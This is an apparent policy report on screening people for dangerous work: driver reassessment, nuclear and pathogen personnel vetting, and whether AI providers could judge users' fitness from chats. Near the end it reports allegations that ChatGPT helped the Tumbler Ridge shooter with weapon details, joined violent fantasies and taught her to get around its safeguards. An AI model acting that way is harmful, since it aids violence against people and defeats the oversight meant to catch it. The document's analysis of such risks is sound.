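|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 85,287 | 34.3% | 6.5% |
| Drugs | 5,443 | 39.3% | 9.2% |
| Too many penalty points | 3,314 | 72.9% | 4.9% |
| Other reasons, often a mixture | 38,058 | 44.8% | 10.1% |

Overall, about 38% of the drivers committed a new offence with penalty points, and about 8% lost their licence again. Drivers with too many penalty points mostly kept breaking the rules, but usually in minor ways, so few of them lost their licence again. The true rates of misconduct were certainly higher, because the register contained only detected offences that led to a fine of at least €40 or a heavier penalty.

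Drivers' past offences helped predict what kind they would commit next. Among the former drug offenders, 5.7% later committed a drug-driving offence, compared with 1.3% of everyone else. The difference was smaller for alcohol, at 7.1% against 5.5%. Kühne and Hundertmark also cite earlier German research that found the number of a driver's violations predicted future risk better than their seriousness did. Minor violations predicted later trouble as well as running a red light did. An AI developer might likewise learn more from a user's repeated minor breaches than from one serious breach, although nobody has shown this for AI misuse.

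### Why these rates can't show that the MPU predicts behaviour

Even if only 8% of relicensed drivers lose their licence again, this does not show that the examiners chose well, because we don't know what the people who failed would have done if they had been allowed to drive.

Suppose examiners assess 1,000 drivers, pass 600 and fail 400, and 48 of those who pass (8%) later lose their licence again. If 8% of the failed drivers would also have reoffended, the assessment is no better than choosing at random, because it failed 32 of 80 future offenders, or 40%, the same share as it failed of all drivers. If 30% of the failed drivers would have reoffended, it failed 120 of 168 future offenders, or 71%, which would be respectable. The authorities couldn't tell these cases apart by counting reoffenders, because they would see the same 48 in both.

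Kühne and Hundertmark had a version of this problem in their own data. When a driver lost their licence again, the researchers stopped counting that driver's follow-up time for that measure, because people who are not driving would otherwise look very safe.

Kühne and Hundertmark can't even compare people who passed the MPU with people who never took it. They estimate that roughly 40% of relicensed drivers regained their licence without taking it, including first-time drink-drivers below the 0.16% limit. The register doesn't record the examiners' conclusions, because the law bars licensing authorities from passing them on. The study also left out people who took unusually long to regain a licence, and the researchers suspect that many of them had failed the MPU at least once. Including them could have provided a little evidence about how drivers behave after a negative report.

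The missing outcomes are hard to observe when mistakes are dangerous. An authority could license a random sample of the people who fail, but few would accept this for repeat drink-drivers, and hardly anyone would for people who might build a weapon. A developer could instead test applicants but grant access regardless of the results for a while, perhaps for a capability of modest risk. But it would have to wait for some of them to misuse the capability, and there might be too few cases to learn from.

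### A measure can succeed without working

Kühne and Hundertmark distinguish between a measure that succeeds and one that works. A rehabilitation course succeeds if the people who have taken it go on to behave acceptably, and it works if it caused them to behave better. A course that halves reoffending works, but it doesn't succeed if the remaining rate is still unacceptably high. A course can also succeed without working, if its graduates seldom reoffend only because less disciplined drivers never signed up.

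Germany approves these courses only if their graduates' reoffending rate is not much higher than the average for comparable relicensed drivers, so a course that changed nobody could meet the standard. The standard makes some sense because other road users care mainly about whether a driver is now safe. But someone deciding whether to copy the courses elsewhere needs to know whether they work.

If 1 in 10,000 applicants is an attacker, an AI developer that approved 1,000 applicants at random would have about a 90% chance of approving no attackers. A few years without an incident would therefore be almost no evidence that its screening worked.

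The MPU may still reduce drink-driving, even if its forecasts are poor. It keeps people off the road until they pass, and the prospect of a blood test gives them a strong reason to stop drinking. It may also deter drivers who have never taken it. The reoffending rates can't separate these effects from the examiners' skill at picking out dangerous drivers.

### Testing every older driver

From 2009, Japan required everyone aged 75 or over to take a cognitive test when renewing a driving licence, but at first the result did not affect the renewal. Since 2017, anyone with a poor result has needed a doctor to rule out dementia before getting the new licence. In principle, researchers could have used the early years to check whether people with poor results crashed more often. Inada and colleagues (2023) instead studied what happened once the results began to affect renewals.

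The University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety—but at a Cost* reports an analysis of national police data going back to 2012, which estimated that the change in screening led to about 3,670 fewer collisions involving older drivers and 959 more injuries to older pedestrians and cyclists. Collision rates fell among men, while injuries rose in some age groups of both sexes.

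The researchers think many men gave up their licences voluntarily or drove less. If so, the policy reduced collisions partly by discouraging people from driving, whether or not they had dementia. Some who gave up driving probably then got hurt while walking or cycling. Subtracting one total from the other wouldn't give a net benefit, because they count different things and a single collision can injure several people, including people outside the older driver's car.

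Refusing AI access could shift harm in a similar way. A hospital's security engineer who can't use a strong model might miss a flaw that an intruder later exploits. The developer's records of misuse would not include that attack, just as a count of collisions between cars leaves out an 80-year-old who falls off a bicycle.

The American evidence is weaker. *Impact of driver licensing renewal policies on older driver crash involvement* (Hamann, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared renewal rules in 13 US states between 2000 and 2019, using data on 19 million drivers aged 40 or over who had been in crashes. Seven of the states loosened their rules, for example by allowing more people to renew online. Among drivers aged 65 to 74, crash rates were 8% higher (margin of error 1% to 16%) where people seldom had to renew in person than where they always had to. Among drivers aged 75 and over, looser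 rules were associated with an 18% higher injury rate in an analysis that allowed five years for the effect to appear, but the margin of error ran from zero to 39%.

The estimated differences in crash rates were about twice as large for drivers aged 40 to 64, although these could be due to chance. Larger differences in this group would be surprising if renewing in person mattered mainly because it exposes unfit older drivers. When Hamann and colleagues looked only at states that had changed their rules, the difference for drivers aged 65 to 74 shrank from 8% to 2%. The states with looser rules may have had more crashes for other reasons.

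Renewing in person is also very different from taking a psychological test. A clerk might notice that someone is confused, or the trip to the office might persuade a frail driver to stop driving. Hamann and colleagues couldn't assess the effects of vision, knowledge or road tests, because the rules on these varied too little between the states.

A 2008 study by Mitchell, described by Spannhorst and colleagues, compared France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. It found no evidence that any license renewal procedure or medical examination affected the overall safety of drivers aged 65 and over. Such a comparison could easily miss a small effect, because countries differ in their roads and driving habits. But Australian researchers also found no benefit from age-based assessment, and road safety did not change when Illinois stopped road-testing drivers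 aged 69 to 74 and began checking the oldest drivers more often.

New Zealand's experience is more encouraging about the test itself. From 1999, drivers aged 80 and over had to take a practical road test every two years. Each failed test was associated with a 33% higher risk of a crash, even after researchers accounted for age, gender and minor traffic violations, so the test did measure something relevant. But suppose that 3 in 100 drivers who never failed would crash over some period. The figure for drivers with one failure would then be 4 in 100, so barring 100 of them would stop 4 who would have crashed and 96 who would not.

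### Does personality predict driving ability?

The tests for older drivers mostly concern health and skill. *The Impact of Two MMPI-2-Based Models of Personality in Predicting Driving Behavior* (Tinella, Caffò and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the MMPI-2, a general personality inventory, could predict some of the same abilities. In the study, 187 healthy Italian drivers aged 18 to 64 took the MMPI-2 and tests from the Vienna Test System. One group of personality scales covered traits thought to matter for driving, such as sensation seeking and self-control, and the other covered more disturbed traits, such as aggressiveness and psychoticism.

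The personality scores alone explained between 1% and 13% of the variation in the four abilities that the researchers measured. Adding age, gender and education raised this to between 16% and 42%. For attention under pressure, for example, the driving-related scales explained 11% alone and 41% with those three factors added.

After this adjustment, introversion was the only personality trait with a statistically significant link to any of the abilities, and it was linked to slower hand movements. Nine scales and four abilities make 36 possible links, and about two would be significant by chance alone. A developer that already knew an applicant's age and education would have learned almost nothing more about these abilities from the inventory.

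Before the adjustment, people who scored high on sensation seeking did better on all four tests, probably because many of them were young. But Tinella and colleagues also review other research that links sensation seeking to speeding and drink-driving. Someone can be both quick to react and eager to take risks, so a good score for ability doesn't guarantee that they will drive responsibly.

The study didn't measure crashes or driving on real roads, so it doesn't show that personality is irrelevant to safety. Tinella and colleagues cite an earlier study in which emotional stability, social responsibility and willingness to accept risk improved predictions of how people drove on the road. That study used a short questionnaire designed for drivers, which may be more useful for this purpose than a long clinical inventory.

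### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The MPU has advantages that a test for AI access would lack. Most drivers who take it have already done something dangerous, and knowing that history can improve a test's predictions more than a better questionnaire would. Bad outcomes are also common enough to study. About 38% of relicensed drivers committed another registered offence within three years, whereas the earlier worked example assumed that only 1 applicant in 10,000 was an attacker.

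Much of driver testing measures skill. A person who reacts too slowly to a light on a screen may well react too slowly in traffic, and usually doesn't want to crash. With AI, skill also helps people who misuse it deliberately, so a good score on such tests would not be reassuring, and no blood test can detect malicious intent.

The German approach is better suited to reckless users than to malicious ones. Suppose a security researcher uses an AI model to break into a company's network without permission, and the developer suspends the account. If the researcher asks for access again, a reviewer could ask the MPU's questions about what happened, why, and what would prevent it next time. The reviewer could check the answers against the account's logs and require training before restoring access. Relying on the same review would be much riskier with a suspected attacker, who could rehearse remorseful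 answers.

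## How are people screened for work with pathogens, nuclear weapons and aircraft?

High-security employment is the closest existing parallel to screening users of dangerous AI. It involves relatively few people, any of whom might do enormous harm, and their employer sees most of them every working day. The entry checks rely mainly on records and interviews, and there is little evidence that adding a personality test would identify someone who intends harm. Much of the remaining protection comes from colleagues and doctors who notice that a person has changed. A company that deals with its users only online would find this monitoring the hardest part to copy.

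### The US nuclear programme, step by step

The US military certifies people before they can work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense's manual for this process, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended 2022), divides the jobs into two classes. "Critical" jobs, such as serving on a missile crew, involve both access and technical knowledge, and normally require Top Secret clearance. "Controlled" jobs, such as operating a crane, involve access but not technical knowledge, and require Secret clearance. Commanders must keep both classes as small as the mission allows.

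A certifying official decides on each candidate, making what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". The official checks the results of a recent background investigation, reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. Medical staff review the candidate's health records and tell the official about anything that could affect reliability. If the records are inadequate, they carry out their own evaluation and consult a mental health specialist "when indicated". Candidates also undergo drug testing, but the procedure doesn't include a personality test for every candidate.

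After certification, the official must observe certified people frequently, and certified people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. They also undergo a new background investigation every five years.

If a certified person starts taking a strong painkiller or is under short-term stress, for example, the official can suspend them from nuclear duties without starting to remove them from the programme. Suspected suicidal behaviour always leads to suspension until the person has had a mental health assessment. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year.

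To remove someone, the official must explain the reasons in writing, and a second official reviews the decision. The person can return if the problem no longer exists. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder, for example, must complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, then pass a new screening and a psychological evaluation. An earlier instruction from the Department of Defense (2012) says that removal is not a punishment and need not count against a person in other work. That is important because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide their problems.

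The Department of Energy runs a parallel programme for its own nuclear staff. Its *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged two older schemes, one of which required an annual supervisor's review, medical assessment, management evaluation and security review.

### How many people lose their certification?

The best published figures are old. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that the military removed 5,128 of the 119,625 people certified for nuclear weapons work in 1975, or 4.3%, and 1,900 of 66,510 in 1990, or 2.9%. Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, alcohol abuse for 11%, and mental, physical or character traits for 20%. Most of the others followed convictions, negligence or a poor attitude.

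Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. The figures don't establish his other conclusion, that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. A soldier who smokes marijuana or dislikes the job isn't necessarily unstable, and nobody knows whether any of those removed would have misused a weapon.

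The figures do show that a significant share of people who passed the entry check later lost their certification. If 3% of a group lose it each year, about 14% will have lost it after five years. Some of them presumably had problems that the first check missed, while others developed problems later.

More recent evidence suggests that many exclusions needn't be permanent. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes an Air Force review of 3,167 security staff whom the programme had earlier rejected or removed. The Air Force found that 2,628 of them, or 83%, could regain eligibility. Some had recovered from medical problems, and others had been excluded under rules that the military had since dropped, including one about poor job performance after hypnosis, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong.

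Inspections also encouraged excessive caution. Before reforms that followed two reviews in 2014, inspectors could fault a unit for certifying someone improperly even if that person had done the job without trouble. Some units responded by suspending people for every medical appointment off base. Officials at one nuclear wing told GAO that less adversarial inspections had made staff more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes.

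### When colleagues don't report what they see

Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people. Abrams reports that all four had held nuclear certification. One was an 18-year-old Marine who shot himself in a guard tower. For several weeks he had talked about suicide and injured his arms with a needle, and he had said he was a dead Vietnam soldier reborn. He would have been removed from the programme if this behaviour had been reported, but it came to light too late.

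Another was a technician on a missile submarine who shot two crewmates and a pawn shop clerk before killing himself. The navy later learned that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and had claimed to be a trained assassin. Nobody had told his superiors. A third man suffocated an elderly couple, and a navy review of his case reportedly found nothing wrong with the screening.

None of the four misused a nuclear weapon, so the killings don't show that the programme failed at its main task. The absence of a nuclear attack doesn't show that it succeeded either, because launching a missile takes several people, and codes and guards would also hinder a single unstable person.

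### Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Anyone who needs unescorted access to them must pass a security risk assessment. *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB), describes the assessment. Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crimes, drug use, mental health history and military discharge. The FBI then searches criminal, terrorism and immigration databases.

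The grounds for refusal include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, suspected links to terrorism, and citizenship of a country that the US considers a sponsor of terrorism. A person is also barred if a court or similar authority has committed them to a mental institution. Approval lasts five years. During that time, the FBI receives an automatic notice if the person is arrested, and by 2009 it had begun to recheck names about every six months.

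Screening for work with dangerous pathogens and toxins is mostly a check of records against fixed rules, and no clinician examines the applicant. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that voluntary treatment, or a condition such as depression or bipolar disorder, doesn't disqualify anyone. It reports that 192 of 31,349 applications (0.6%) were rejected. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. Appeals could only correct factual errors, so these 22 were presumably rejected because of wrong information.

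NSABB took the low rejection rate as a sign that laboratories were already screening out unsuitable people before they applied. The National Research Council pointed out that the rate could equally mean the assessment was too lenient, and that nobody could tell which was true without knowing how many applicants were dangerous.

In 2012 the government added a stricter tier for the most dangerous agents, including those that cause anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and regularly afterwards. They must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The rules leave much of the method to each laboratory and don't prescribe a particular personality test.

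### Why the advisory board opposed a national programme

After the FBI blamed a government scientist for the 2001 anthrax letters, officials considered requiring everyone who worked with select agents to go through a programme like the nuclear one. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised against it in 2009.

The board's first reason was that, unlike warheads, most of the listed agents exist in nature, and a tiny sample can grow into a large quantity. Even perfect control of laboratory staff would therefore remove only part of the risk. (Open-weight models similarly limit what an AI developer can achieve by vetting its own users.) The board also feared that the best young scientists would choose fields with fewer rules, or that research would move abroad. The country might then develop vaccines more slowly, and that delay could do more harm than a rare malicious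 insider.

The board debated psychological testing at length. It accepted that a set of tests often detects major mental illness, but thought subtler problems were harder to detect. Identifying someone with malevolent intent appeared "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". The board found no persuasive evidence that the tests could predict an insider attack, and no objective way to judge reliability from the results. Some high-containment laboratories did test their staff, but mainly to avoid accidents in stressful work.

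The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion. It found that integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to theft, can predict ordinary misconduct at work, but it knew of no research linking the results to the kinds of betrayal that matter for national security. It also cited a review that found mental illness was no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

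The board held its own preferred remedy to a lower standard of evidence. It recommended attentive laboratory leaders and a culture in which people report concerns, largely because many of those it consulted considered this the best defence. It hadn't shown that good leadership stops attackers. Several of its members were microbiologists, whose field a stricter programme would have burdened. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and the board's doubts about personality tests fit the research on violence prediction.

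### The case of Bruce Ivins

NSABB wrote its report without a briefing on the anthrax investigation's findings about personnel reliability. Two years later, an expert panel argued that closer attention to one man's medical history could have prevented the attacks.

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he had posted the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people and killed five. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. A federal judge later ordered a panel to examine Ivins's mental health and gave it access to his sealed psychiatric records.

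The records showed that Ivins had told mental health professionals he had committed break-ins. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* reports that the panel also described a diagnosable mental illness, troubled relationships with women and an obsession with a sorority. The panel thought he had acted for revenge and to redeem himself after others questioned his work on the anthrax vaccine.

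According to Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011), the panel found the FBI's case persuasive and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from work with dangerous pathogens. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) quotes the panel as saying the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". The disqualifying information was in his medical record, and the panel believed Army staff could have obtained it if they had looked.

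The panel's recommendations included closer scrutiny of medical records and making consent to their release a condition of a security clearance, The Washington Times (2011) reported. The panel didn't argue for a test that identifies bioterrorists, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of its members believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists. One member was struck by Ivins's ability to "wall-off" parts of his life. Someone who can do that might well get through an interview, and each colleague might see only a harmless part of that person's life.

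Some people doubt that Ivins was guilty. A National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory evidence, but not the behavioural evidence, and concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. Henry Heine, a former colleague, argued that Ivins could not have produced so many spores at the institute without anyone noticing. If the doubters are right, Ivins was a troubled man who worked at the institute for more than 25 years without attacking anyone, and barring him would have been a false positive.

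Even if he was guilty, the panel read his file in hindsight, much as people now read the Austrian army's finding about the Graz attacker. The case is a reasonable argument for reading medical records before giving someone access to anthrax, because such jobs are few and a mistake could be disastrous, but it offers little evidence of how many harmless people the same rule would exclude.

### The Germanwings crash

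On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Lubitz had passed selection for pilot training in 2008, a few months before severe depression interrupted his course. Aviation doctors knew about this episode and certified him as fit after he recovered. French investigators found that he probably fell ill again in December 2014. He saw several doctors over the next few months, and one recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. Neither the doctors nor Lubitz told the airline or the aviation authorities. Like other pilots who hide an illness, he could have lost his career by disclosing it.

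European Union rules adopted in 2018, which took effect in 2021, require airlines to make sure that pilots have had a psychological assessment before they begin commercial flying. Airlines must also give pilots access to a support programme that helps them with problems without punishing them. The authorities also carry out random alcohol tests.

The new assessment might not have stopped Lubitz. He began flying for Germanwings in 2014, after recovering from his first depression and before his second began. An examiner could have asked about his history, but the aviation doctors already knew about it. A support programme addresses this problem better because pilots can turn to it at any point in their careers, though someone determined to hide an illness could still avoid it.

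American pilots already had a similar scheme. According to the National Research Council, trained volunteers from the pilots' union approach a colleague whom other pilots think shouldn't be flying. The volunteers keep no written records and work independently of management. This secrecy probably makes pilots more willing to raise concerns, but it could also prevent an airline from learning about a dangerous pilot.

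### What does continuing observation add to the entry check?

An entry check can detect only problems that are present when someone applies. Suppose 15 members of a workforce will be dangerous at some point over five years, but only five of them are dangerous when they apply. A test that catches 70% of dangerous applicants would stop three or four of the 15. The real proportions are unknown, but Lubitz's second depression and the changes in the young Marine at Bangor both came after certification.

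Colleagues who observe someone at work can compare them with how they were last month, while an examiner who doesn't know them compares them with other people. Colleagues also see behaviour that the person hasn't prepared for an assessment. The National Research Council concluded from research on insider attacks that people rarely act without warning, and that training helps others recognise the signs.

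Like the studies of mass shooters, that research starts from known attackers, so it can't show how many harmless people show the same signs. NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to be the temporary result of something like a bereavement or divorce. Peer reporting would therefore produce many false alarms, but they needn't do much harm if the first response is a conversation or a short break from dangerous work.

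Whether people report a concern also depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. At Bangor, people saw the warning signs but told nobody who could act. Junior researchers may hesitate to report a senior scientist. The National Research Council warned that a duty to report won't work in a laboratory where people don't trust the managers.

The entry check is still useful even without a personality test. It keeps out people with known disqualifying records and may discourage others from applying. It also lets the employer obtain consent for later checks and explain what staff must report.

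### What could an AI provider copy?

The table compares what an employer can do with what a company can do if it knows its users only through their accounts.

| Practice | User's employer | Remote AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Read personnel and medical files | Sometimes, with consent or legal authority | Only if applicants hand them over |
| Notice changes in someone's behaviour | Yes, through supervisors and colleagues | Only in how they use the account |
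| Recheck criminal and terrorism databases | Sometimes, through the government | Only with the government's help |
| Make approval expire | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend access, give reasons and allow a review | Yes | Yes |
| Give a suspended person other work | Yes | No, but it can leave safer models available |
| Require a second person for the riskiest actions | Yes | Yes, if the user belongs to a team |

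Temporary suspension may be the most useful practice to copy. A provider could pause access to the most dangerous capability while it looks into a concern, set a deadline for a decision and have a second reviewer check any permanent ban. It could also let users pause their own access, much as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted researchers to be able to step back from dangerous work during a difficult period without stigma. Voluntary pauses would help with a conscientious person in a crisis, but they wouldn't stop a deliberate attacker.

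A two-person rule doesn't require anyone to judge character. The nuclear programme's version forbids pairing two people who both have only interim certification. After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation regulator advised airlines to keep two crew members in the cockpit at all times, though a year later it let airlines decide. An AI provider could require a second approved user to confirm the most dangerous requests. The rule would burden small teams, as laboratories told NSABB, and an attacker with two accounts could defeat it unless the provider had verified that the accounts belonged to different people.

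The nuclear programme also has rules for people whom supervisors don't regularly see. The Department of Defense requires an "equivalent level of confidence" in them. Officials can seek this through extra interviews, drug tests, medical and credit records, and contact with a civilian employer, and a senior official must approve each person's monitoring plan. The military treats these people as exceptions, but nearly all of an AI provider's users would be in their position, and the provider would have neither the staff nor the legal powers to investigate them all this way.

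An institution that vouches for its researchers could do some of this screening, since its supervisors already know them. It would have to tell the provider promptly when someone left or lost access to the laboratory, but it could keep medical details private. A security researcher who works alone has no supervisor to notice a change, so the provider would have to rely on other safeguards or offer that person a less dangerous model.

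## Could an AI company judge fitness from users' conversations?

A remote AI provider has its users' conversations, and some people tell a chatbot things they would hide from an employer or a psychologist, but it can't ask a user's colleagues whether that person has changed. Companies already search chats for threats and signs of crisis. Judging a user's character from chats would be much harder, and there is little evidence that it would identify dangerous people.

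### From messages to a decision

Software would score a user's messages. It could be a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, or a language model that receives the whole chat history and rates the user on a trait such as impulsiveness. The company would set a threshold and either automatically restrict any account with a score above it or send the account to a human reviewer.

The score could reflect a lasting trait such as callousness, a temporary state such as psychosis, or a stated intention to shoot someone. Traits take the most guesswork, because few people describe themselves as callous. A stated intention takes the least, though someone still has to judge whether the user means it.

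OpenAI screens for violence mainly by looking at what users say and do. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, first flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, or ban the user. If the company finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police. Users can appeal against a ban.

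This process resembles the structured professional judgement that clinicians use with violent patients, but the reviewers have never met the person and usually have only the chats. OpenAI's description gives no sensitivity or positive predictive value for any stage, so outsiders can't tell how often the process is right.

### What can text reveal about a person?

Language models can infer something about personality from ordinary writing. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Facebook status updates of 1,000 people and asked them to score each person on five broad traits. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers. Newer models may well do better.

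But a model that agrees with a questionnaire may still be poor at predicting what someone will do. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and aggressive or violent outcomes. Suppose a model could estimate psychopathy from text about as well as those models estimated the five traits, with a correlation of about 0.29. If the text contained no other information about violence, the model's score would correlate with those outcomes at about 0.29 × 0.284, or 0.08. That corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even a model that reproduced the psychopathy scores perfectly would reach only about 0.66.

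Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) used a firmer comparison in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*. They studied 683 hospital emergency patients who shared their Facebook histories, 114 of whom had a recorded diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, their program predicted depression with an AUC of 0.69. Text can therefore give some warning of a later diagnosis, but a diagnosis is a poor guide to violence.

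Violent intent is harder to study because so few users carry out an attack. A developer could train a classifier on messages its staff had labelled as threatening, then report how often the classifier agreed with the staff. The classifier would be useful for sorting messages, but if the staff tended to mistake dark fiction for planning, it would learn the same mistake and still score well.

Approved users' chats might also contain little to analyse. A virologist's work account could be almost entirely protocols and data tables. Once applicants knew their chats counted, they could fill an account with patient, considerate messages, perhaps written by another model. Evidence from before the application would be more reliable, as with the Austrian army's finding.

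### Detecting age and distress

Companies already infer some personal characteristics from how people use their products. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active and the age of their account. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can correct the mistake with an identity check. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects Canadian social media companies to do something similar under a proposed age limit. Most adults would pass based on their search and posting history, while people close to 16 would have to show photo ID or scan their face.

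Errors in predicting a user's age are tolerable because the user can correct them with a document that proves their age. A company that inferred violent intent would have no equally simple way to correct its mistakes, because no document can prove that someone doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

Signs of distress are closer to what a fitness assessor would want to know. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show them in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so that share can be converted into a number of people.

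| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

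Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers can't be added together. They are also estimates of how many people show possible signs, not how many have a disorder. OpenAI warns that small changes in its methods could change the figures considerably, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect such rare cases.

As a rough calculation, suppose 560,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a classifier detects 80% of them while clearing 99.9% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 448,000 users and wrongly flag about 800,000, for a PPV of 36%. A specificity of 99.9% is far higher than any violence risk tool has achieved.

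OpenAI also reported that a new model gave the desired response in 92% of difficult test conversations about mental health. That number measures how well the model replies, not how accurately the company can tell which users are ill.

A PPV of 36% may be acceptable for OpenAI's current uses. ChatGPT may respond more gently, suggest a helpline or encourage the user to talk to a friend, which does little harm to a healthy user. If OpenAI's system and human reviewers find signs of acute distress in a teenager, the company may also notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. In April 2026 it was preparing to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive a similar alert. OECD's *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (2026) pointed out that false alerts could cause distress and violate users' privacy. Using the same classifier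 to take away a scientist's access would be harder still to justify, because the hundreds of thousands of healthy people it flagged could all be refused.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to a local school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

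Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account. Mother Jones (2026) reports that she had been describing scenarios involving gun violence, and according to one of the later lawsuits, the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), and some recommended telling the police. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and took no further action.

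OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

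The reasons for the decision are disputed. In September 2026, 30 people who were at the school during the attack, including students and teachers, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended contacting the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department was involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any part in such decisions.

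More of the conversations have since come out through the press. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes an article alleging that ChatGPT gave the shooter a vivid account of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) says the article's journalist also found that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) reported allegations that ChatGPT had helped with 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If these reports are right, ChatGPT was also failing at the simpler task of refusing to help.

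### Was this a failure of prediction?

OpenAI noticed Van Rootselaar without a personality assessment. Its software flagged the account, reviewers read the conversations, and some of them were worried enough to want the police involved. The failures came afterwards, because the company had set a high bar for referring users to the police and didn't notice that she had returned after the ban.

Prediction still mattered, because the reviewers had to decide whether they were reading a fantasy or a plan, and they disagreed. But deciding what to do about one person's repeated descriptions of gun violence is a much narrower task than ranking hundreds of millions of people by how dangerous they seem. The flag had already raised the base rate, as a warning sign does in the two-stage screening described earlier.

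The case also looks clearer now than it could have in June 2025. A fair judgment of the decision depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI banned around that time and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter includes neither figure. Failing to report this account looks very bad if there were three such accounts, but if there were 30,000, the police could hardly have investigated them all properly.

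Even small error rates could produce many mistaken police reports, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning a killing, and the software flags all of them along with 0.01% of everyone else, or about 80,000 harmless people. Spending ten minutes on each case would require around 330 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford. If those reviewers recognised every real plan and wrongly referred only 1% of the harmless users, the police would still receive 880 reports a week, 800 of them mistaken.

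Monitoring a small group of approved users would be much easier. With 100,000 users and a false alarm rate of 0.1% a week, reviewers would have to check about 100 harmless people each week, and would already know each person's name and employer.

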